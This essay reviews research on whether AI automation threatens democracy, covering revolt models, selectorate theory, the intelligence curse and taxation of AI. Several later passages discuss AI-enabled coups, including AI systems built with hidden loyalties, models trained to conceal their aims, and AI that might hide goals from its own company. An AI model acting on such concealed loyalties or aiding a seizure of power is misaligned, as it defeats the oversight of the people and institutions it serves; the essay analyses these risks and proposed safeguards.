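In the second case, automated force makes revolt hopeless. A successful revolt would halve the incomes of people who are already poor, and one that drones quickly crushed would leave them even worse off. The elite can keep nine-tenths of all income without making concessions.

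In the third case, inequality is the same but a revolt costs less, and people could quadruple their incomes by rising up. To prevent this, the elite would have to give away 30 per cent of national income, three times as much as before automation. So a technology that made workers unnecessary could increase what people can demand, as long as it did not also protect the rulers from revolt.

A country might pass through the third case on its way to the second. If software replaces office workers before machines replace soldiers and police, then for a time the public will have lost most of its income but could still bring down a government. Frightened elites could respond by sharing a great deal or by automating the police as fast as possible. The commitment problem gives them a reason to prefer automation, because people might not believe any promise short of a permanent transfer of power.

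Economic growth does not affect the answer in this model, because average income appears on both sides of the comparison. If AI made the country ten times richer, a poor person in the third case would have $100,000, twice as much as before automation, and could have $400,000 after a revolt. In the model, their incentive to revolt would be the same as without that growth. But someone living comfortably on $100,000 has more to lose by being shot, so greater wealth would probably make revolt less likely than the model implies.

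Automation more consistently raises the danger of a coup. When the elite's share rises to 90 per cent, each member has $810,000 and loses $216,000 to the same 30 per cent tax, twice as much as before. Poorer voters would also want a higher rate. And a coup would cost the elite less, because machines keep producing when workers walk out in protest. This half of the theory is the more worrying one for existing democracies.

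However, the political scientist Carles Boix, in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), identifies two forces that might reconcile the rich to democracy. He argues that people mind taxes less as they grow richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them, and that owners tolerate elections better when they can move their assets beyond a government's reach. He also notes that how hard it is to exclude people from voting depends on the technology available to the opposition as well as to the government.

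### Strikes, taxes and the valley of democracy

Acemoglu and Robinson count strikes among the threats that worry elites, but their condition for revolt has no separate term for strikes. A strike hurts the elite without anyone seizing power, so people can use it far more often than revolution. A strike that halts half the economy for a month loses about 4 per cent of a year's output, and employers will pay a good deal to avoid that. If machines do nearly all the work and a month-long strike halts only 1 per cent of the economy, the loss is less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Inequality can make revolt more tempting, but nothing in automation makes up for the lost power to strike.

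The basic model also leaves out the state's need for money. In the model, the government returns all tax revenue, minus waste, to the population. Real governments spend much of their revenue on soldiers, officials and debts, and most raise it largely from people's work and spending. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a state financed by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its people productive or let them take part in politics. It could also do without many of the officials, police officers and judges who can now refuse an order.

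In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, combined several of these points in an image of democracy growing in a valley between industrialisation and automation. Before industrialisation, elites lived off land, which a popular government could easily confiscate and divide. Industrialists had less to fear from voters, because a factory is hard to split up and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also benefited from tax-funded schools that trained their workers. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, because workers lived close together in cities, armies needed mass recruits, and a disturbance in one place could interrupt production in many others. Full automation would reverse most of this. Elites would lose nothing by closing the schools, and many people living on public payments might demand a large share of fortunes that no longer had a visible connection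 to effort.

Garfinkel adds a simpler argument from history. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for about two hundred. He estimates about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. The length of the record adds little by itself, because some two-century trends, such as witch-hunting in Europe, reversed, while others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, lasted far longer. The long history of dictatorship is informative about the future only if the conditions that produced it return, so the forecast depends on the economic argument.

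### Why governments and firms might stop investing in people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), apply the same reasoning to everyday policy. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. A state that relies on income tax builds schools because educated citizens earn more. A technology company offers free meals and laundry because a programmer could leave for a competitor. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove the first of these reasons.

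They call the result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They expect the new curse to be stronger because oil runs out and producing it still takes some workers. In their example, most parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but the teacher would lose the job if the state no longer gained by paying for schools and the parents had no wages. They propose the make-up of government revenue as a warning sign. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a large rise would suggest that the curse was taking hold.

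Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people once their labour was no longer needed, partly because a regime that bought off its people could return to repression later. This is the commitment problem again, but here surveillance and cheap drones might ensure that the threat of revolt never came back. They conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy already to avoid this outcome.

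The intelligence curse is less convincing for countries where votes still count. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work and bring in far less than they cost. Pensioners vote, and younger workers expect to become pensioners. The second of Drago and Laine's two reasons can therefore support people for decades after the first has gone, if elections still constrain governments when most voters are in the pensioners' position. The liberal case against this whole view depends on elections continuing to do so.

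In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which advanced AI lets the rich withdraw from society. He compares them with feudal lords, who were far above their peasants but still needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and owed them customary duties. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays wages and buys food and services with the profit, and the state taxes several of these transactions. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household. It would then need no employees or customers and would make few transactions that a government could tax. Carvalho says that AI might instead bring abundance and greater freedom.

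Carvalho and Garfinkel disagree about taxation. Garfinkel expects redistribution to become simpler and less disruptive, which would frighten elites and tempt them to end democracy. Carvalho expects income to become so hard to tax that governments struggle to pay for basic services. By Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, rich people who can avoid taxes have little reason to organise a coup, so democracy would be safer if Carvalho is right, though voters would get much less from it.

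### Two accounts that depend less on revolt

In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and considers the fear of revolution unlikely to have been the main cause. Von Knebel gives more weight to economic growth that reduced inequality, rulers' need for willing soldiers, and the rising value of educated workers. The review also finds little connection between how heavily armed a population is and whether it lives in a democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

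This evidence counts against a theory about guns more than against one about unrest, because strikers and crowds can shut down a city without firing a shot. But von Knebel also weakens the argument from labour by pointing out that schooling takes decades to pay off and its benefits spread across the whole economy, so any one factory owner had little to gain by supporting it. If industrialists were never the main reason for public schools, their loss of interest in educated workers would do less harm than Drago and Laine fear.

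The review still concludes that automated labour and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy, and that automated armies and cheaper repression make them worse. It adds that democracies may lose advantages that helped them survive once established. Soviet planners, for example, could not process enough information to run an economy centrally, but AI might help a future dictatorship do so. Such a dictatorship might provide decent services to keep people content, and von Knebel suspects that this kind would be the most stable. People would then be comfortable but powerless, and living standards alone would not reveal their lack of power.

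Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek's *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024) describes a danger that requires neither full automation nor a coup. It argues that inequality gives the wealthy more influence over policy and encourages corruption, populism and public discontent. Weakened democracies are then less able to reduce inequality, so it rises further. Mass job losses could speed up this cycle, and a country could end up with much wider income gaps and a much weaker public voice while still holding elections. This cycle is more plausible than a scenario in which robots do all the work, because each step resembles something that has already happened in existing democracies. It also leaves more room for recovery, since reforms to campaign finance, competition law or union rights could interrupt it at several points.

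### How fast, by whose choice and for whose benefit

These writers assume very different timescales. Garfinkel considered the next several centuries. Carvalho, writing in January 2025, took seriously forecasts of human-level AI in under five years. Drago and Laine expect a gradual acceleration, with robotics holding back the transformation of physical work. They also expect several competing powers rather than one that takes over the world. A slow change would give voters time to respond while they still had jobs and could strike. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual change might never produce a crisis obvious enough to make voters respond.

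These accounts also differ on whether anyone has to intend the outcome. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites calculate what they would gain from repression, concession or a coup. Carvalho says the path he traces is "not a conspiracy" and attributes it mainly to short-sighted, step-by-step adaptation. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise competition most. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps human officers in command may fall behind a rival. If they are right, replacing greedy leaders with public-spirited ones would help very little, because the new leaders would face the same pressures.

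These writers disagree most about who would end up in charge. Carvalho worries about a small human elite that controls the machines. Drago and Laine expect humans to control the most powerful organisations for at least a while. Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose control too. Politicians might stay in office but depend on AI systems to draft laws, interpret existing ones and carry out more decisions than anyone could check. Companies might let AI choose their investments and suppliers. Such an economy could grow quickly while more and more of its output went to purposes no person had chosen. In the worst case, people might be unable to afford land, energy or food.

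This last possibility goes beyond entrenchment, since no ruling group would remain to be entrenched. For it to happen, the public would have to lose its bargaining power, and owners and ministers would also have to keep handing over decisions even after noticing that the results no longer suited them. Competition gives them a motive to continue, but they would have strong motives to stop and far more power to do so than the public. A human elite that no longer depends on the public is therefore the more likely outcome, at least at first.

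Public payments would not fully solve either problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxes AI companies and distributes the proceeds, people come to depend on the state while the state depends less on them. A basic income would protect living standards for as long as the government wanted to pay it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it is a transfer, and people who cannot strike or revolt need some other reason to believe it will continue.

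### Acemoglu on choosing the direction of technology

Acemoglu now argues that AI could destroy American democracy, but he does not think this is inevitable. He said that if the country continued to destroy jobs and increase inequality, "U.S. democracy is not going to survive" (Angelo, 2026, *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail' warns U.S. democracy won't*). He thinks wealth taxes may be necessary but insufficient, because workers at every skill level also need a part in producing growth.

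In his 2006 book with Robinson, democracy fails when the elite finds it worth overthrowing. *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026) focuses more on workers who have stopped believing in it. Dizikes (2026) summarises the evidence in *Retooling to help democracy revive*. American middle-class incomes grew by about 2.5 per cent a year in the three decades after the Second World War, but by about 0.5 per cent a year in recent decades. The richest 1 per cent's share of income rose from 10 to almost 20 per cent. Computers replaced many clerks and factory workers without degrees, while the new jobs went mostly to graduates, and politics also divided by education. On this account, workers could give up defending democracy well before the elite stopped needing their labour.

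There is little evidence that AI has already done this. Angelo reports that American companies announced 1.2 million layoffs in 2025, of which a little over 50,000, about 4 per cent, were directly linked to AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies to Acemoglu that new technology has always destroyed some jobs and created better ones. Amodei expects that AI will be able to do the new jobs too, which would make that record less reassuring.

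Acemoglu proposes developing AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. He wrote *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson. A summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, lists their main proposals: grants for inventions that create new tasks, taxes that no longer favour automation, stronger competition policy, protection for workers' expertise, and a say for workers in how employers use AI. Drago and Laine also believe that societies can choose which technologies to build. As a precedent, they say that scarce bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite, and that cheaper iron later armed many infantry and spread power more widely.

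But nobody chose iron for its political effects, and an army that refused it would have lost. Competition is also the main difficulty for Acemoglu's proposals. Thierer warns that regulating AI could lose the United States its lead over China, and Kulveit and colleagues, who fear the technology far more than he does, expect governments to find that argument persuasive. Acemoglu's proposals could work where AI that assists a nurse or an electrician is more profitable than AI that replaces them. Where replacing people is cheaper, a government would have to impose costs on its own companies for years. Workers can press for that while employers still need them, as the New York printers did.

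## The view that AI lets rulers manage without loyal supporters

A ruler who no longer needed the public's labour would still need people to carry out his orders. Mosca thought a king who got rid of his ruling class would have to build another, and dictators have always depended on officers, officials and allies who could desert them. Some researchers fear that AI will end this dependence. This could happen before AI replaces most workers, because the people who keep a ruler in power are far fewer than a country's workforce.

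### What a leader owes his supporters

Selectorate theory explains a government's policies by the number of supporters its leader has to keep. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq let every adult vote, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

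Suppose a leader has a budget of 1,000. He can spend it on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 to every person in the country, or divide it among his W essential supporters, who would then get 1,000/W each. If W is 5,000, each supporter would get 0.2 and would prefer the water. If W is 50, each would get 20 and would prefer the money. Supporters would value the two options equally if W were 1,000. A fall in W from 5,000 to 50 would therefore shift policy from public goods to private favours, even if the leader, the budget and the country's needs stayed the same. A leader who insisted on clean water would risk losing his 50 supporters to a rival who promised them the money.

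The more easily the leader can replace his supporters, the more of the budget he can keep. For example, the rival might divide the whole 1,000 among 50 people picked at random from the selectorate. In a selectorate of 100, a supporter who defects has an even chance of a place worth 20, so the leader must pay him at least 10. In a selectorate of 100,000, the chance is one in 2,000 and defecting is worth only 0.01. The leader could pay each supporter 5, keep 750 and still have their loyalty. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders who care only about staying in office would choose rigged elections with universal suffrage, which combine a small coalition with a very large pool of possible replacements.

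AI could change both numbers. Long before it could run a ministry alone, a system that did most of an official's work would make him easier to replace, so he could demand less for his loyalty. This resembles enlarging the selectorate from 100 to 100,000 in the example. Later, AI could reduce W itself, and the formula gives no answer when W reaches zero. A leader who needed no supporters could keep the whole budget, or provide clean water if he wanted to. In selectorate theory, a leader's public spirit is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy, since leaders do what their coalitions require. Without a coalition, policy might depend entirely on the ruler's public spirit. 80,000 Hours notes that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to silence or torture dissidents, though he might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

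Such a ruler might also fear a revolt, a threat that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add to the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. A leader can appease potential rebels with more public goods, or withhold goods that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly. The leader's choice depends partly on where the government gets its money.

The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its logic. At the extremes, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' index of coalition size almost coincides with a standard measure of democracy, so it is hard to tell whether good policy comes from large coalitions or from free newspapers and independent courts. Between the extremes, India, Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and the Soviet Union of 1990 all have the same score. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the theory's data in 2008 and argued that the original tests did not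 properly separate coalition size from democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the statistical criticism but reported that new tests still supported their theory.

Some support comes from comparisons among dictatorships. *The Personalist Penalty* examines economic growth using eight sets of income data and six measures of personal rule. It found that wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the gap came mainly from regimes in which one person or a small group held power. So the size of the ruling group seems to matter even without free elections.

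A ruler needs able officials to avoid this penalty, but officials who are capable and united can strengthen the state and also overthrow him. In Harvard Gazette's *Why China has an edge on artificial intelligence* (2023), the political scientist Yuhua Wang calls this the Sovereign's Dilemma. Members of the government assassinated about a quarter of China's emperors. Able officials with no ambition would solve the dilemma, so AI might appeal even to rulers who already have plenty of staff.

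### New allies in place of old ones

A ruler can weaken his supporters without automating their work, by finding others who depend on him more. Kaire suggests in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that AI wealth could make this possible. This extends the argument of his book *The Road to Repression* (2025) about dictators who opened their economies to private business and foreign trade. Human rights abuses increased in about half of these countries, although many economists had expected the opening to loosen the dictators' control.

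Kaire's explanation is that party officials and officers feared that a new business class would push them aside. Where these insiders were strong enough to threaten a coup, the ruler had to reassure them, often by attacking the opposition. To compensate the party elite for accepting reforms, for example, Mexican presidents turned on opponents they had long tolerated.

A boom in AI could shift the balance of power between ruler and elite towards the ruler. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI firms that share Xi's priorities and disciplines entrepreneurs who are more independent. If the people who grow rich in this industry owe their success to Xi, they could give him a second base of support and let him ignore parts of the old elite.

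Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go. The article's headline extends the idea to America and to "kowtowing elites", but his example is China. His theory also leaves the effect on the public uncertain, because a ruler with weak insiders has less need to attack the opposition on their behalf, but also has fewer people around him who could stop him from attacking it.

### AI that obeys one person

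In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden describe a ruler who could do without human supporters. They assume AI systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can do a soldier's job. They consider both sudden seizures of power by force and gradual ones, in which an elected leader removes one check on his power after another, as in Venezuela.

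There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but almost none in established democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. Military AI would have only the loyalties people built into it, and they could build it to obey one person. A head of state could defend this by arguing that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, although soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders and such a system would not.

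In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said such an arrangement would violate the spirit of the American constitution. He was not confident that the text forbids it, because its drafters never considered robot armies. The right instructions are also hard to write. If a president and a legislature each accuse the other of breaking the law, an AI system told to follow the law still has to decide which is right.

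A second danger is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system could appear to serve a ministry or an army while favouring somebody else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary. By 2025, researchers had already trained models to conceal their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and his co-authors expect detection to become harder if one company's AI becomes far more capable than the systems its inspectors use.

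Exclusive access could be dangerous even if no ministry or army used AI. A few executives or officials who kept the strongest systems to themselves would have better planning, persuasion and legal advice than their opponents. Companies already use some models internally for months before releasing them. A government that merged all advanced AI development into one project would narrow access further.

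Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over the country it supplied. He points out that the weapons needed soldiers to operate them and that governments bought from several firms. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would remove the competition between suppliers.

People who seize power also have to govern. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through much of society. If AI could do the work of those who stopped cooperating, a similar government might survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could help existing dictatorships survive as well as new ones, because automated police and soldiers could protect a dictator whose coalition had abandoned him. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in countries such as China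 and Russia, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks that a democratic leader would have to overcome.

### Elections that decide very little

Hadshar gives less weight than Davidson to seizures of power and more to a slower route. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete by offering larger state payments. Voters grow richer and are mostly content, while a few people decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public reads.

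Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people already vote, and that groups who fought for this right would not give it up just because the economy had changed. Hadshar agreed that America was unlikely to abolish the vote, and she expects governments to share some of the wealth. But she worries that people who live on state payments and cannot strike would depend on the goodwill of those in charge. They might also miss the change if it happened quickly or if the AI they asked for advice was biased.

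This route is easier to believe than a robot coup in one respect, because money and control of information already influence elections. But it is harder to recognise, because an election in which both parties offer higher payments may mean either that oligarchs have captured politics or that voters want the payments. Dahl's test would help to distinguish these explanations. If voters could still prevail over the suspected oligarchs, for example by breaking up an AI company against its owners' wishes, elections would still matter.

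### Accomplices, rivals and technicians

The plotters would have to trust one another. A colonel who helps a president seize power knows that the president may later replace him with a machine, and Forethought expects a successful plotter to be able to discard even his closest allies. This is another commitment problem, because the president cannot credibly promise to reward people he will soon stop needing. Well-informed accomplices should therefore refuse to help. But a president who openly demands obedient machines does not have to recruit conspirators, and the officials who approve each purchase may never have to decide whether to join a coup.

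Rulers would also have to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a company able to build a system that hides its loyalty from inspectors should worry that the system is hiding other aims from the company. He thought even a one in twenty chance of this should deter a chief executive with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company would have better tests than outside inspectors, and that companies may deploy AI widely despite such doubts. He accepted that the fear would make some plotters hesitate. But it protects the public only if plotters judge the danger correctly, because a ruler who wrongly trusted his AI could still take power and might then lose it to the AI.

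*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI systems can move across borders, and a state that relies on punishment has no way to punish them. This would matter a great deal if the systems had aims of their own, but a ruler would not need to frighten systems that reliably did what he wanted.

Rivals with equally good AI could expose a plot or plan against it. Davidson answers that their AI could advise them but not command the government's drones or exercise the government's legal powers. This is convincing if the plotter is a head of state, who can decide which systems the government installs, but less so if it is a company with several close competitors, since the company has no such authority and its competitors would gain by exposing it.

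People must also install and maintain the machines. Davidson expects an automated army to use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, while contractors and security staff look for interference. He says one company may be unable to control them all secretly. Armies also tend to buy new technology slowly. Hadshar finds this more worrying than reassuring, because an army with little practice in checking AI might suddenly adopt it in a crisis. The United States built the atomic bomb in four or five years when it feared Germany would build one first.

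Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler who depended on a few technicians could be less secure than an ordinary dictator. If he needed 50 engineers and only 100 people in the country had the necessary skills, each engineer would have an even chance of being chosen by a rival who took power, and so could demand a lot in return for loyalty. The ruler would depend less on these engineers if many more people learned the job, or if machines could maintain other machines. Until then, AI might shift power from generals to engineers without making the ruler any safer.

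### What the proposed safeguards depend on

Forethought wants governments and AI companies to adopt safeguards before AI can help much with a coup. Some of these would limit whom AI may serve. Governments could forbid officials from using government AI to benefit a political party, and could divide command of military AI so that no one person controls enough of it to seize power. Companies could write similar limits into their government contracts and the documents that describe how their models should behave.

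Such rules work only if courts, legislators or companies are strong enough to enforce them against a head of state, and if the law itself remains sound. Leaders who dismantle a democracy often change its laws, so an AI system that always followed the law might end up serving the leader who rewrote it.

If an army bought its AI from several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could not control all of the army's AI. This works only if several companies keep pace with the most advanced AI and develop their systems independently. If they all used the same company's AI to design their products, a hidden loyalty could still spread to every supplier. Forethought therefore advises against a single national AI project unless a country needs one to reduce other risks. The drawback of this advice is that a single project might better protect the technology from foreign theft and reduce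 the competitive pressure to neglect safety.

Shared access would let opponents and overseers use AI systems as good as the ruler's. Forethought proposes giving almost everyone access to strategic and analytical AI, but offering powerful hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Several government bodies would supervise military research. The plan depends on legislators, auditors and opposition parties remaining independent and knowing how to use the systems they receive. Wider access also makes it easier for terrorists and hostile states to obtain dangerous tools, so even under this plan few people would have access to the most dangerous systems.

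Companies could also train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. The AI would have to recognise such an attempt, which is difficult because lobbying and searching for security flaws are often legitimate. Companies must also prevent anyone from removing the training, so Forethought recommends independent audits and security measures that bind even senior executives. Even if all of this worked, whoever decided when an army of machines should refuse orders would gain power, and people may disagree most about that decision during a constitutional crisis.

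Forethought tentatively suggests that only human soldiers should respond to an uprising by citizens, and that autonomous weapons should be forbidden to fire on those citizens. This would preserve a long-standing check on a ruler's use of force, because soldiers can refuse orders. It would also require the government to keep paying for a human army that it might no longer need for war.

80,000 Hours warns that closer government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. Talking about the danger of a power grab could also lead some people to seize power before their rivals do. Forethought is hopeful mainly because even powerful people benefit from limits on everyone while they do not know who would win a struggle for control. This reason weakens once one company or leader is clearly ahead.

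## The view that elections, property and taxation will keep elites in check

Forethought considers the danger new and wants new safeguards against it. Goldstein and Salib think that markets, elections and taxes can provide most of the protection needed if they are suitably updated. They defend these institutions over very long periods, including the settlement of space, but their argument also covers the decades in which AI might take over human work. They object that pessimists extend a trend into the future without considering how voters, competitors and legislators would respond to it.

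### What Marx left out

Wages today are far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power, although Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Goldstein and Salib credit property rights and freedom of contract with the economic growth since then, and elected governments with the welfare state. Nobody in Marx's time could have predicted the details, such as the job of ultrasound technician.

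Early leads in industry also faded. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained large advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets now. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a government can break up a company that competitors fail to weaken, as the United States did with Standard Oil. A company with an early lead in AI could also face substitutes and a government breakup.

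However, the recovery Marx failed to foresee was slow. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recall "Engel's Pause", the period from about 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose quickly and real wages stagnated. Few British workers could vote in those years, so voters cannot have ended the pause. The comparison with Marx shows that forecasts of permanent concentration can fail badly. It is weaker evidence on whether elections would correct the problem by themselves, because workers later gained the vote and better wages in an economy that still employed them.

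### Why a jobless majority could tax the owners

Unemployed people are now a minority whom everyone else can outvote, but if AI displaced most workers, people without earnings would be the majority. If average income were $90,000, every percentage point of tax, shared equally, would pay each person $900 a year, until the tax began to shrink the economy. As Goldstein and Salib put it, "voters do not want to starve". Voters could dismiss the government without understanding AI or economics, because they would only have to notice that life was getting worse.

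Goldstein and Salib also argue that, contrary to the usual fear of monopoly, owning all the AI that did useful work would leave a private company politically vulnerable. Its owners would have very few votes, so a politician could promise to tax the company heavily, regulate it or seize it, and lose hardly any support. Such policies would slow growth, but Goldstein and Salib expect them to last as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the country's wealth.

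In their account, redistribution would also address Kulveit and colleagues' fear that an automated economy would stop serving human wants, because people who received a large share of national income would still be its main customers. Some would save part of the money and buy shares in AI. As ownership spread, the government would come to depend on many citizens to hand over the tax on their machines, and those citizens could refuse, much as workers can strike.

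The comparison between owning AI and being able to strike is doubtful. When nurses strike, the state cannot seize their skills to keep the hospital running. But a government could seize a data centre and keep it running if the engineers cooperated or other machines could do their work. People who own AI through a pension fund cannot switch it off. Widely held shares would give many people a reason to resist a government that broke the law, but much less ability to do so than their labour once gave them.

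### Human wages and cheap weapons

Goldstein and Salib doubt that human labour will become worthless, mainly because a wage depends on what the alternative costs. If an hour of AI time sold for $500 because drug companies wanted all they could get, a school would have to outbid them to use the same AI to teach a class. A human who taught equally well could then charge almost $500, and better AI would raise human pay.

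The effect reverses if AI time becomes so plentiful that an hour costs $1. It also fails if AI and people compete for the same scarce land or energy, or if explaining a task to a human costs more than the human's work is worth. Some customers may prefer people, and that preference could grow as they became richer. Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know how these forces would balance. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found, in one economic model, that wages could rise forever if automation came slowly enough, but would collapse if it became complete. Not all economists accept this forecast. Daniel Susskind, for example, thinks that societies might keep people in some jobs, such as medicine or politics, out of a sense of moral obligation.

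Cheap weapons might also give rulers more reason to fear their citizens. Goldstein and Salib borrow this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that new technology could let ordinary people cause mass destruction. A government facing that threat might want contented citizens, but it would also have a strong pretext for watching everyone. Bostrom himself described a scheme in which each person wears a collar of cameras and microphones. The ability to kill thousands is also a poor replacement for the strike, because it gives leverage to whoever is reckless enough to threaten it, and they need not share the majority's aims.

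### Who would own the AI

Much depends on ownership, and Goldstein and Salib criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about it. Goldstein and Salib distinguish four cases but do not work out how much leverage citizens would have in each.

If the government owned a single dominant AI system, it could raise money without any private person's consent. Citizens could still vote, and the engineers who ran the system could still refuse orders, but nobody else would have much to withhold from the government. Elections would also become more dangerous, because the winner would control nearly the whole economy. The losing party would have nothing to fall back on, so it would be less willing to accept defeat.

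Citizens would be better placed if a handful of companies with similar systems competed fiercely. Competition would lower prices, customers could switch, and a government could turn to another supplier if one defied it. The companies would also have reason to report one another's crimes. But competing companies can still be political allies, and all of them would want low taxes.

In a third arrangement, many cheap models, nearly as good as the best, would do most valuable work. This most resembles an economy of small farmers or shopkeepers, in which the state has to collect taxes from millions of people who can each make collection difficult. Drago and Laine hope for this arrangement in *The Intelligence Curse*. They would let people and small businesses adapt models to their own local knowledge, and would build defences against misuse so that governments had less reason to centralise the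 technology. Cheap models would not guarantee widely shared income, because if anyone could copy the software, profits would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, power stations and land.

Lastly, billions of AI agents might own themselves and sell their work to buy energy and computing time. No human elite would then own the workforce, but AI agents would have the leverage that human workers had lost. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect people to control such agents through politics. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an AI-run corporation grow only as it built a record of trustworthiness. They could also tax AI, which might do less harm than taxing people, since an AI may not value leisure and so may have no reason to work less when taxed.

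People in that world would be more like the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model than like the poor. They would live on the work of AIs that outnumbered them, and would have to persuade those AIs to accept it. Giving each AI a vote would not help, because copies are cheap and whoever could afford the most computers could buy the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest constitutional limits on the AI share of the vote or on how fast AI can reproduce.

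Citizens therefore keep the most leverage where ownership is divided and the least where the state owns everything. This raises a problem for some popular plans to share the wealth.

### AI as a citizen's adviser

AI might also help voters make better choices. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that AI can make the ability to analyse information widely available, as the printing press did for information itself. He cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, which found that where American newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about the candidates and relied less on party labels, and their representatives worked harder.

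Hall's more ambitious idea is an automated delegate for every citizen. It would follow council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, claim unpaid benefits, comment on proposed regulations and track what elected representatives do between elections. Most people have no time for this, so politicians can neglect them in favour of organised interests. A delegate would also reduce the dependence on expert leaders that Michels blamed for oligarchy.

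Hall's own experiments show that this is far off. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but few established newspapers. An AI system that advised on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording reversed its recommendation. Agents given long, repetitive tasks started to express different political views. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they accomplished almost nothing.

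Engineers may fix these faults, but ownership is the harder problem, as Hall recognises: "We don't own our agents". A citizen who asked an agent to file a complaint against the company that runs it, or to advise on how to vote on a tax on AI companies, could not be sure whose interests it would serve. Hall wants something like the legal duty that a trustee owes a client, with technology that would expose any breach. The companies' published rules for their models do not provide this, because each company writes, interprets and enforces its own rules and can change them at will.

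A loyal delegate could tell a million people that their representative had betrayed them and help them organise a protest, but the protest's effect would depend on whether anyone in power still had to care what the protesters wanted.

### Taxes on AI and shares in it

Governments would first have to replace the revenue they now raise from work. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of British. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

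(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax on it rises. With ε set at 1 for illustration, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5 per cent of national income if workers receive 60 per cent of income. If their share falls to 10 per cent, the limit is about 9 per cent.

Governments could tax profits instead, but a company whose main assets are software and patents can assign them to a subsidiary in a tax haven. Taxing owners directly has costs too. Dorrell reports a study by International Monetary Fund researchers of a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain. In the study, the tax restrained inequality, but households lost more than twice as much income in total as the government collected.

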